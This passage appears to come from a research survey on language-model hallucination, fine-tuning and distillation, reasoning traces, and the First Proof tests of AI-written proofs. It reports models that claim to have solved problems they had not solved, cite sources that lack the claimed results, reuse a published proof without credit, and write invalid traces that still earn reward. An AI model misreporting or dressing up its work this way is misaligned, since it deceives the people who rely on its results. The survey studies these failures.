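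The signal was already nearly perfect in the smallest model, but accuracy was not. Brzezinka asked each model five times who each athlete was, and counted the model as correct on an athlete only if all five answers passed a strict check.

| Model size | Famous athletes correct, strict grading | Famous athletes correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
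| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

When small models failed, they usually identified the person correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers failed strict grading because a length limit cut them short, so the lenient column is the better guide. Among the famous athletes, separating right answers from wrong ones was much harder. The concentration measure did no better than checking how uncertain the model was about its first token. A classifier trained on the internal activity reached 0.93 in the largest model, but its results were inconsistent across models and grading thresholds, and Brzezinka treats that score as only suggestive. In a small Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature that separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73.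 That feature also responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation.

In 2,520 answers from the Bielik models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged reply. A model can therefore carry a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar without showing it in its answers.

Unlike some other models, Google's Gemma-4-12B declines questions often enough to study. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that it declined questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mainly those with weaker familiarity signals. Altering the model's activity to make well-known names look less familiar steadily increased refusals. A separate signal in later layers could suppress refusals without changing familiarity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested whether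 models recognise named people, similarly found that some models often declined when names were little known, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography. These results suggest that how often a model invents an answer depends on its later training as well as on what it has stored.

### How the surrounding text selects the guess

When a model answers without knowing a fact, the popularity of the possible answers can't fully explain which one it gives. Famous names appear more often in training text, which could lead a model to favour them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with questions about scientists that each had a right and a wrong candidate. If models favoured famous names, they should have made more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but they made fewer in every setting tested. In one GPT setting, for example, the error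 rate was 8.2% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% when it was not. Models may have learned enough about famous scientists to rule them out.

Text elsewhere in the prompt can also influence the answer, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, asked models to complete factual sentences such as "The original language of A Secret was", where *A Secret* is the title of a work. Llama-3 8B answered "French", but when the researchers put the unrelated text "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" in front, it answered "Japanese". An unrelated sentence about the opera composer Amilcare Ponchielli similarly changed the answer for another title from "English" to "Italian".

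The experiment combined about 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated sentences. Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell slightly, from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed, many of them presumably from one wrong answer to another.

Cheng and colleagues checked by hand 500 candidate answers that ranked in the top three with the unrelated sentence but outside the top ten without it. In 84.4% of cases, the candidate was the right type of answer, such as a language for a question about language. In 81.6%, it drew on some feature of the unrelated sentence, such as Honda's country. In 71%, the model had combined the two.

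The order in which an answer forms inside the model fits this description. Cheng and colleagues converted the vector at the last token into words after each layer. In one Llama-3 example, the top word was mostly "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and "Japanese" only at the final layer. The type of answer was readable before any particular answer, as we would expect if the question's form supplies the type and other information then narrows down the answer.

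They also found two competing pathways to the last token, one carrying information from the question and the other from the unrelated sentence. Both were active whichever answer the model gave. The researchers took 1,000 cases where the unrelated sentence had determined the answer and blocked its pathway at two layers where it seemed most important. In 465 cases, the model switched to an answer based on the question. Blocking the question's pathway in 1,000 cases where the question had determined the answer switched 225. More than half the answers in each group stayed the same, so these two layers can't account for the whole effect.

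Unrelated sentences influenced Llama-3 70B about as often as the 8B model, so greater size alone did not remove the effect. However, all the models tested were base models completing isolated sentences, with no training as assistants and no chance to reason before answering. The study is therefore better evidence of how models form a guess than of how often a current chatbot would make this mistake.

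Earlier text can also keep a model from giving a fact that it is able to recall. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, then had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer until the model accepted it. When they asked again with the whole conversation in view, Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases, compared with 42 when they replaced the earlier conversation with just the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The other small models in this comparison did not show a statistically reliable difference, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

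### Sentence patterns as cues

The grammar of a question can also act as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives the example "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense but has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?". A model can still answer "France". One explanation is that it has learned to associate that sequence with geography, so the sequence and the word "Paris" are enough to produce the answer.

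To test whether models can learn such an association, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. The examples covered 17 kinds of fact, such as countries, occupations and genres, and each kind had its own grammatical pattern. They kept the wording vague so that words like "located" would not reveal that the answer was a place. In one sentence about countries, the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the answer.

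They then tested the models with five variants of each sentence. The exact variant repeated the training wording, the synonym variant swapped in words of similar meaning, and the antonym variant reversed the meaning. The disfluent variant used random words with the same parts of speech, and the paraphrase kept the meaning but changed the grammar. They tested each variant in-domain, with the pattern for that kind of fact, and cross-domain, with a pattern from another kind. For example, a cross-domain test might use the genre pattern to ask about a country.

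The table gives accuracy for the instruction-trained models, with the in-domain score first and the cross-domain score second. The Paris questions only illustrate the variants, since the real test sentences were vaguer.

| Variant | Illustration | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
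| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Reversing the meaning barely affected in-domain accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same. Accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the exact, synonym and antonym variants. Switching to the pattern of another kind of fact reduced it by 0.37 to 0.54, although the vague wording still meant roughly the same thing. Accuracy was low everywhere for the nonsense sentences, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is a striking example but not typical. Grammar was seldom enough to produce a correct answer without some familiar or sensible wording.

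Part of the cross-domain drop may come from unfamiliar wording in general. The 1B model scored only 0.53 on in-domain paraphrases, not much better than its 0.42 on exact sentences with a borrowed pattern. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model may be unable to use a fact it has seen in only one wording. But the 13B model scored 0.84 on paraphrases and still fell to 0.40 with a borrowed pattern, which suggests that the pattern's association with another kind of fact also lowered the score.

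The design also encouraged this result, because the sentences were so vague that their pattern was the main clue, apart from the subject itself, to whether the answer should be a country or a genre. The experiment therefore shows that models can tie facts to sentence patterns when the training data link the two, but not how often ordinary training data have this effect.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in four existing models, using tasks from a public collection of instruction-training examples, and found mixed results. When the models classified the sentiment of tweets, accuracy on the synonym variant fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. When they judged whether one sentence follows from another, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell less, from 0.61 to 0.46, and Llama-4-Maverick's hardly changed (0.84 to 0.81). Only OLMo-2-7B is confirmed to have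 been trained on these tasks, and none of the four was a reasoning model.

Their definition of the two conditions is also a problem. They didn't know exactly which patterns the models had seen with which examples, so they counted a pattern as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it didn't. A model will usually do better on rewordings of a question it got right than on rewordings of one it got wrong, so some drop from in-domain to cross-domain would appear even if the model had learned no link between patterns and subjects.

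A model might instead answer "France" because it has memorised that Paris and France go together, whatever the sentence. Chughtai and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation: some attention heads raise the scores of words associated with a name regardless of the question. Shaib and colleagues reason that a model relying on memorised pairs would do well on every variant with every pattern. The fine-tuned OLMo-2 models clearly did not, which counts against memorised pairs as the main explanation for those models. The researchers acknowledge that Llama-4-Maverick's nearly unchanged scores on the second task look more like memorisation. The single reply "France" to a nonsense question about Paris fits both explanations.

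## What do models learn from copying expert answers?

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on expert answers written by people or by a stronger model. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and the resulting model is called an imitation model. By copying expert answers, a model could learn their style, the facts in them, and a method for working out an answer. A good expert answer contains all three, so researchers have had to run experiments to tell which of them a model learns.

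### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

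But on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitation models also did not improve on tests of general knowledge and coding, however much ChatGPT text they learned from. Their style did improve, as the table shows. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit.

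| Measure | Before training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a program by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the program's policy (its rule for choosing actions) according to the rewards that follow. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good each situation is and so makes the adjustments less noisy. ChatGPT gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and was mostly right. The best imitation model used the same layout, but all four differences on its list were wrong. For example, according to its answer, REINFORCE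 uses a separate critic for each action and learns the policy and the actor separately. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, and the actor is the policy. About the only correct information was that actor-critic methods combine an actor and a critic, which is clear from the name.

Crowd workers who don't know the subject could easily miss these errors. (The researchers left coding prompts out of the comparison because such workers can't judge them reliably.)

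Narrower training did raise factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test. Fine-tuning on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, closing more than half the gap to ChatGPT. The examples probably helped the model recall facts it had already stored and give them in the short format the test required, since so few examples are unlikely to have supplied many of the facts tested. Format may also explain part of the earlier fall from 20% to 15%, because the test accepts only exact matches and the model had just learned to write like a chatbot. The researchers describe fine-tuning as a light way of extracting a model's knowledge, and found that starting from a larger model helped far more than adding imitation data.

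### Facts the model has not learned

An expert answer may contain facts that the model being trained does not have. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others had suggested that training on such answers teaches a model to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They gave the model 170 attempts at each question, using ten prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if every attempt failed. They fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of facts and tested them all on the same new questions.

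| Facts in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy when training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer was always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Model's top answer was sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped early, before the model had learned most of the unknown facts, they did little harm. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all but had become worse at recalling other facts. When the fine-tuning data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the original model had always answered correctly was 95.6% at the early stop and 55.8% at the end of training. The model also became worse at answering kinds of questions that the fine-tuning data did not include.

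These results suggest that fine-tuning teaches more than style, contrary to a popular view. Gekhman and colleagues agree that most knowledge comes from pretraining. But all the copies in the table were trained on the same short format, and they still differed in how well they could use the knowledge they already had. Training on facts that the model could recall only some of the time worked better than training on facts it recalled reliably.

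Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a model learns from examples it can't predict. It can still lower its average loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. They call this a "blind guess":

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum is over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer for example i, and L is the loss. P does not depend on the question, so the best P is the mix of answers that gives the lowest total loss across those examples.

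To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the right answer to every unfamiliar example was B or C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model came to splitting its probability evenly between B and C. In another version, the target answer for unfamiliar examples was "I don't know", and the model learned to give that reply to unfamiliar questions. When the researchers instead attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random examples, the model's refusals no longer depended on how familiar the subject was. This supports the earlier point that admissions of ignorance must match the gaps in a model's own knowledge, which a human expert writing training answers can't see.

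Gekhman and colleagues also relabelled unknown facts in this way. With training stopped early, the model answered about 22% of all test questions wrongly, down from 57%, and about 36% correctly, down from 43%.

Later work confirms that training on unknown facts does damage, but complicates the explanation. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, first taught a model facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university and birth year. When all the examples for one attribute concerned people the model had not learned about, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy on questions about real subjects fell too. Even a few unknown facts did severe damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. The model's attention to the person's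 name also fell. Geva and colleagues had found that models extract facts from the name. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored this attention and reversed much of the damage.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) identifies interference between similar facts as a main cause. After a model learned that an invented place called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a place called "Loc_fcfb42" caused no such errors, even with many new facts. If the model were only learning a general habit of guessing, the style of the name should hardly matter. But interference does not explain the B-or-C result, so a habit of guessing probably contributes too. The paper reports that self-distillation, which uses the model's own predictions as training targets, let a model learn new facts without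 losing old ones.

The most informative expert answer can therefore be a poor training example for a model that lacks the expert's knowledge. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. Models may have a good deal of stored knowledge to draw on, since *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites a finding by Calderon and colleagues that the main obstacle to factual accuracy is recalling facts, not storing them.

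### What distillation passes on now

Distillation has become much more effective since 2023, mainly for reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes long traces. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The model had gained more than style, since style alone can't produce a correct answer to a contest problem.

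Part of the gain came from more reliable use of skills the model already had. Li and colleagues had several models, before fine-tuning, answer each problem in another mathematics test many times, and kept the best attempt. A single attempt by a fine-tuned model was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, improved only slightly with fine-tuning.

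Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skill more cleanly. Each "fact" was a random table that gives one digit for every pair of digits, so a model can only memorise it. They taught four small models 20 tables, along with chains of calculations in which each step uses the result of the one before. They then trained two kinds of teacher from copies of each model. The fact teacher learned five more tables, and the skill teacher learned branching calculations, where the model has to hold the result of one branch while it works on another.

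The teachers then trained fresh copies of the original models by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. Students of the skill teacher solved 79.1% of branching calculations with structures that neither teacher nor student had practised, compared with 0.7% in a control group. Students of the fact teacher answered only 13.1% of single-step questions about the new tables, and 0.5% of chains that used them.

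The cause was the formula that compares the two sets of probabilities. The usual choice for this method is the reverse KL divergence:

D(P_S ‖ P_T) = Σ P_S(y) log [P_S(y) / P_T(y)]

Here P_S(y) and P_T(y) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token y. Each term is weighted by the student's own probability, so a token to which the student gives a very low probability has little influence. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.1% while the teacher gives it 99.9%. A training step then raises the student's score for the right answer about 70 times less than it would under forward KL, which swaps P_S and P_T. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, much of the factual learning returned. The difference between learning skills and learning facts therefore comes partly from this training method. They found the same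 pattern on real tests, where training with reverse KL raised accuracy in competition mathematics by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve factual recall.

Forward KL does not always solve the problem. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied distillation in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Both versions of distillation improved reasoning but left factual recall worse than ordinary next-token training did. The larger teachers knew more facts than the student, so gaps in the teachers' knowledge can't explain the worse recall. A modified method called switch distillation improved both reasoning and recall.

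Style also transfers separately from accuracy. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of models with under a billion parameters, the student of a reasoning teacher wrote better summaries than the student of an ordinary teacher. But its summaries were no more faithful to the source, scoring 73.1 against 77.8, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Which parts of a worked solution matter?

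To find out what makes reasoning traces useful, Li and colleagues damaged them in different ways before training. They started from 4,618 correct traces and fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
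| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on wrong answers kept about three-quarters of the improvement, while shuffling the steps removed most of it. The models trained on disordered traces had still learned the style of reasoning. Over 92% of the answers from the model trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Some answers referred to earlier calculations that did not exist. A model trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used these words 45 times as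 often as the original model, but its accuracy did not improve.

In the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", Li and colleagues use "content" to mean details within a step, such as digits. Their "structure" includes whether each step follows from the ones before, which in a proof or calculation is part of what makes the answer right. In the terms used here, the experiment shows that some kinds of content matter much more than others for teaching a method, not that layout is enough. The collapse to 2.7% when none of the digits can be trusted shows that they matter too.

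A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain mostly correct steps. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on a larger scale in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then trained other models on either the 22,222 correct traces or the 25,778 incorrect ones. In mathematics, the incorrect traces produced 94.7% of the improvement that the correct ones did. The two sets also led to nearly the same results on science, general reasoning and coding tests.

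One 4-billion-parameter model trained on traces with wrong answers improved by 21.5 percentage points on the problems it trained on, almost as much as the 23.3 points it gained from correct traces. If it had memorised the wrong answers, it should have done badly on those problems. Models also improved when they trained only on problems they could already solve. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise existing knowledge into long, step-by-step work.

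The two sets of traces may differ in other ways, though. Harder problems produce more wrong answers, and they may also produce more instructive attempts. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% when trained on only the 421 correct ones. The correct set was smaller, but filtering had also removed many of the long, exploratory attempts at hard problems. Familiarity may also matter. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), training on wrong-answer traces from a stronger model sometimes helped a student model more than training on correct solutions written by people, apparently because the traces were worded more like the student's own writing. Rewording the human solutions to suit the student improved results.

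### Where the methods come from

If a few thousand traces can bring out a method, the model must already have learned much of it in pretraining. The documents that Ruis and colleagues traced, described earlier, suggest how. For questions about the slope of a line, the influential documents included a JavaScript function that calculates (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) for any two points. Documents that gave the procedure in code or mathematics were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

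The overlap in influential documents between questions of the same type seemed to come mostly from the procedure, and partly from how the documents formatted their steps. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not show this overlap. The researchers did not examine the fine-tuning data, which may also have influenced the answers.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text. These models learned more from later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. Because the experiment changed the training itself, it is more direct evidence that a model can learn useful procedures separately from facts.

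### Traces that do not do the work

A trace can also improve accuracy without containing a valid method for the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. The training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always tries the most promising one next. Because A* has exact rules, a program could replay a model's trace and detect any illegal step, which is rarely possible with reasoning in ordinary language.

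Models trained on 500,000 mazes with solutions but no traces solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Models also given correct traces in training solved 79.9%, and over 97% of their correct solutions came with a valid trace. Models trained on mazes with correct solutions but traces taken from different mazes solved 83.3%, though none of the traces they produced was valid for the maze being solved. On some unfamiliar types of maze, these models did much better than the ones trained on correct traces.

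One possible explanation is that writing more tokens gives a model more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens mean. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than meaning. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it. Consistency may help explain why swapped traces worked here but steps from other problems greatly hurt performance in Li and colleagues' study. Li's traces mixed steps from several problems, whereas each swapped maze trace was a coherent record of a single search.

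Results from such small, specialised models may not apply to chatbots, although the researchers report similar results after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mazes. Results in school mathematics are less extreme. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on valid solutions gave a valid trace with nearly every correct answer, as long as the problems resembled its training data. On less familiar problems, its traces could look plausible and contain correct arithmetic but not be valid derivations. Training on clean traces still considerably improved accuracy on those problems.

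The same model also copied unnecessary steps from its examples. After training on solutions that contained such steps, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems had none, compared with 99.9% after training on minimal solutions. Concise solutions therefore mostly reflected the style of the training examples rather than an understanding of which quantities matter.

These experiments show why it is hard to judge a model by its reasoning traces. By copying the order of steps in expert solutions, a model can learn a method that works on new problems, which makes it better at mathematics. But it can also write a solution that looks the same while getting its answer some other way, and it is more likely to do this on unfamiliar problems, where readers most need the explanation.

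### Training on checked answers

Copying rewards a model for matching every token of an expert answer, and most of those tokens are form. Reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards the result instead: a program compares each final answer with the known solution or runs the code on tests. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each gets the score

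Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where rᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight answers are right, each of those scores about +1.73 and each wrong answer scores about −0.58. A negative score makes an answer less likely in future, so a fluent solution with the wrong number at the end is now something to avoid, however closely it resembles an expert's.

The program usually checks only the final answer, so an invalid trace that leads to a right answer gets the same reward as a valid one. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models this way and measured both answer accuracy and trace validity. Each cell gives the figure before and after this training.

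| Model | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Mazes with loops, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Mazes with loops, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

In the third row, the model became much better at solving mazes, but its traces were valid much less often. A single illegal step makes a trace invalid, so many of the invalid traces may have been nearly right. Still, the reward did not favor accurate traces.

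In other tasks, a bad reasoning step is more likely to make the answer wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO after minimal fine-tuning, and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. Training against wrong answers should therefore indirectly discourage some of the reasoning errors that cause them.

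The method also needs at least one correct answer. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. A model may find the solution to an equation by trying different approaches, but it can't work out an obscure person's birthday that way. Rare facts have to come from more training text or from retrieval.

Many expert answers, such as a historical analysis, have no final result that a program can check. Developers can train a second model, a reward model, to score them, but it may also lack the facts needed to judge them. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When the unfamiliar answers in the training data were all correct, the reward models learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct in general, including false ones. A language model trained with such a reward model could earn a high score by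 inventing details that the reward model can't assess. The researchers found that overrating answers did more harm than underrating them, so they built reward models that avoid giving unfamiliar claims high scores. Language models trained with these reward models wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard ones.

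## Do AI-written proofs prove what they appear to prove?

A program can grade a numerical contest problem by checking the final number, but a proof must be checked step by step, because one false step can invalidate it even if every other step is right. In early 2025, models that did well on numerical contest problems were very poor at proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and experts marked the written solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models consistently claimed to have solved the problems.

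That result was soon out of date. In July 2025, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI earned 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). But Olympiad solutions are short and mostly combine techniques that contestants practise. Current research questions whose proofs are unpublished are a harder test of whether a model can supply the content of a proof. A project called First Proof ran three rounds of such tests in 2026.

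### February: ten unpublished questions

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) collected ten questions from their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had not put the proofs online. When they tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, they got correct solutions only to questions 9 and 10. Tamara Kolda, who wrote question 10, judged the model's method better than her own because it needed less computation. She then found its main idea in an existing paper that the model had not cited.

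On question 6, GPT-5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer and offered a correct but more modest result. Gemini presented a proof that began with correct statements and ended with a very vague explanation. Daniel Spielman, who wrote the question, thought Gemini's approach was unlikely to work.

OpenAI also ran an unreleased model on all ten questions with limited human supervision, and for some questions its staff chose the best of several attempts. A week after the release of the official answers, OpenAI believed that five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had originally thought the same of its proof for question 2, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The organisers had not planned to grade the solutions formally, and they found some of them nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and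 Sciences.

### June: what the referees found

For the next round, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four systems on ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. One was GPT-5.5 Pro, which answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to try approaches and check the results. A technical fault left one harness without an answer to problem 6, so the referees judged 39 solutions. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

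A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution passed no matter how bad its writing or citations were.

Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, passed on six. GPT-5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each passed on five. Princeton's harness, which had technical trouble during its run, passed on one. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, on a randomly evolving system, was novel and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

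The referees repeatedly noticed that the solutions tended to handle routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but pass over the most difficult steps. Some relied on "standard arguments" for a key claim without giving any. Others cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

GPT-5.5 Pro's failures on four problems illustrate this:

- **Problem 8.** The writing was generally clear, and the solution spent a long time on easy material. At the crucial step it had one vague paragraph, which appealed to standard arguments that were not sufficient and to important works that were not relevant.
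- **Problem 3.** The proof rested on two lemmas credited to sources that contain neither. A slightly weaker version of one lemma would still imply a form of a conjecture that was open at the time.
- **Problem 4.** The solution quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem itself and attributed it to a numbered proposition in a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such statement.
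- **Problem 5.** The proof needed a property to hold for every starting state. The theorem it relied on guarantees the property only for "almost every" state, which allows exceptions that together have probability zero. The model cited the theorem as if it covered every state, and so skipped the main difficulty.

The referees noted that the error in problem 5 would be hard for a non-expert to find. It depends on a single word in a sentence that otherwise looks correct.

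The location of the gap is weak evidence that a model is imitating form, because anyone's failed proof is likely to fail at the hardest step. How the model writes about the gap is better evidence. Mathematicians can fairly write "by standard arguments" when an expert reader could supply the missing steps. A model can learn where the phrase usually goes without being able to supply those steps, just as the models in the biography experiments learned that a city belongs in a certain slot before they learned which city.

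Some systems disclosed the gaps in their failed solutions. ProofCouncil made real progress on problem 4 and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. The UCLA system acknowledged that its solution to problem 5 was incomplete. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because GPT-5.5 Pro was instructed to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof. Nobody ran it with a prompt that invited partial results, so we can't tell how much this mattered.

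Citations were poor even in correct solutions, and the referees found missing or wrong references in more than half of the 39. Richard Schwartz wrote Problem 2 as a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had already solved in print. Three systems passed, all by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places, down to the labels of the points, and never cited it. The referees said this would probably get a human author's paper rejected immediately. Adapting the proof still took more than surface copying, because Schwartz had worded the problem so that his theorem did not apply directly. A system had to identify his proof as relevant and then rework it for a different kind of map.

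### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

The third round tested five systems on ten problems with unpublished solutions of up to 12 pages. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes the new marking, in which referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong proof could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank or openly partial answer received zero. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system.

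| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one query per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The penalty works like the one that Kalai and colleagues proposed for factual questions, so a system with low confidence in its proof should submit nothing. Siege, a proof-writing skill that Anthropic supplied for Claude, submitted nothing for five of the problems and was right on three of the other five. The penalty also reflects the hours an expert may spend finding the flaw in a convincing but wrong proof.

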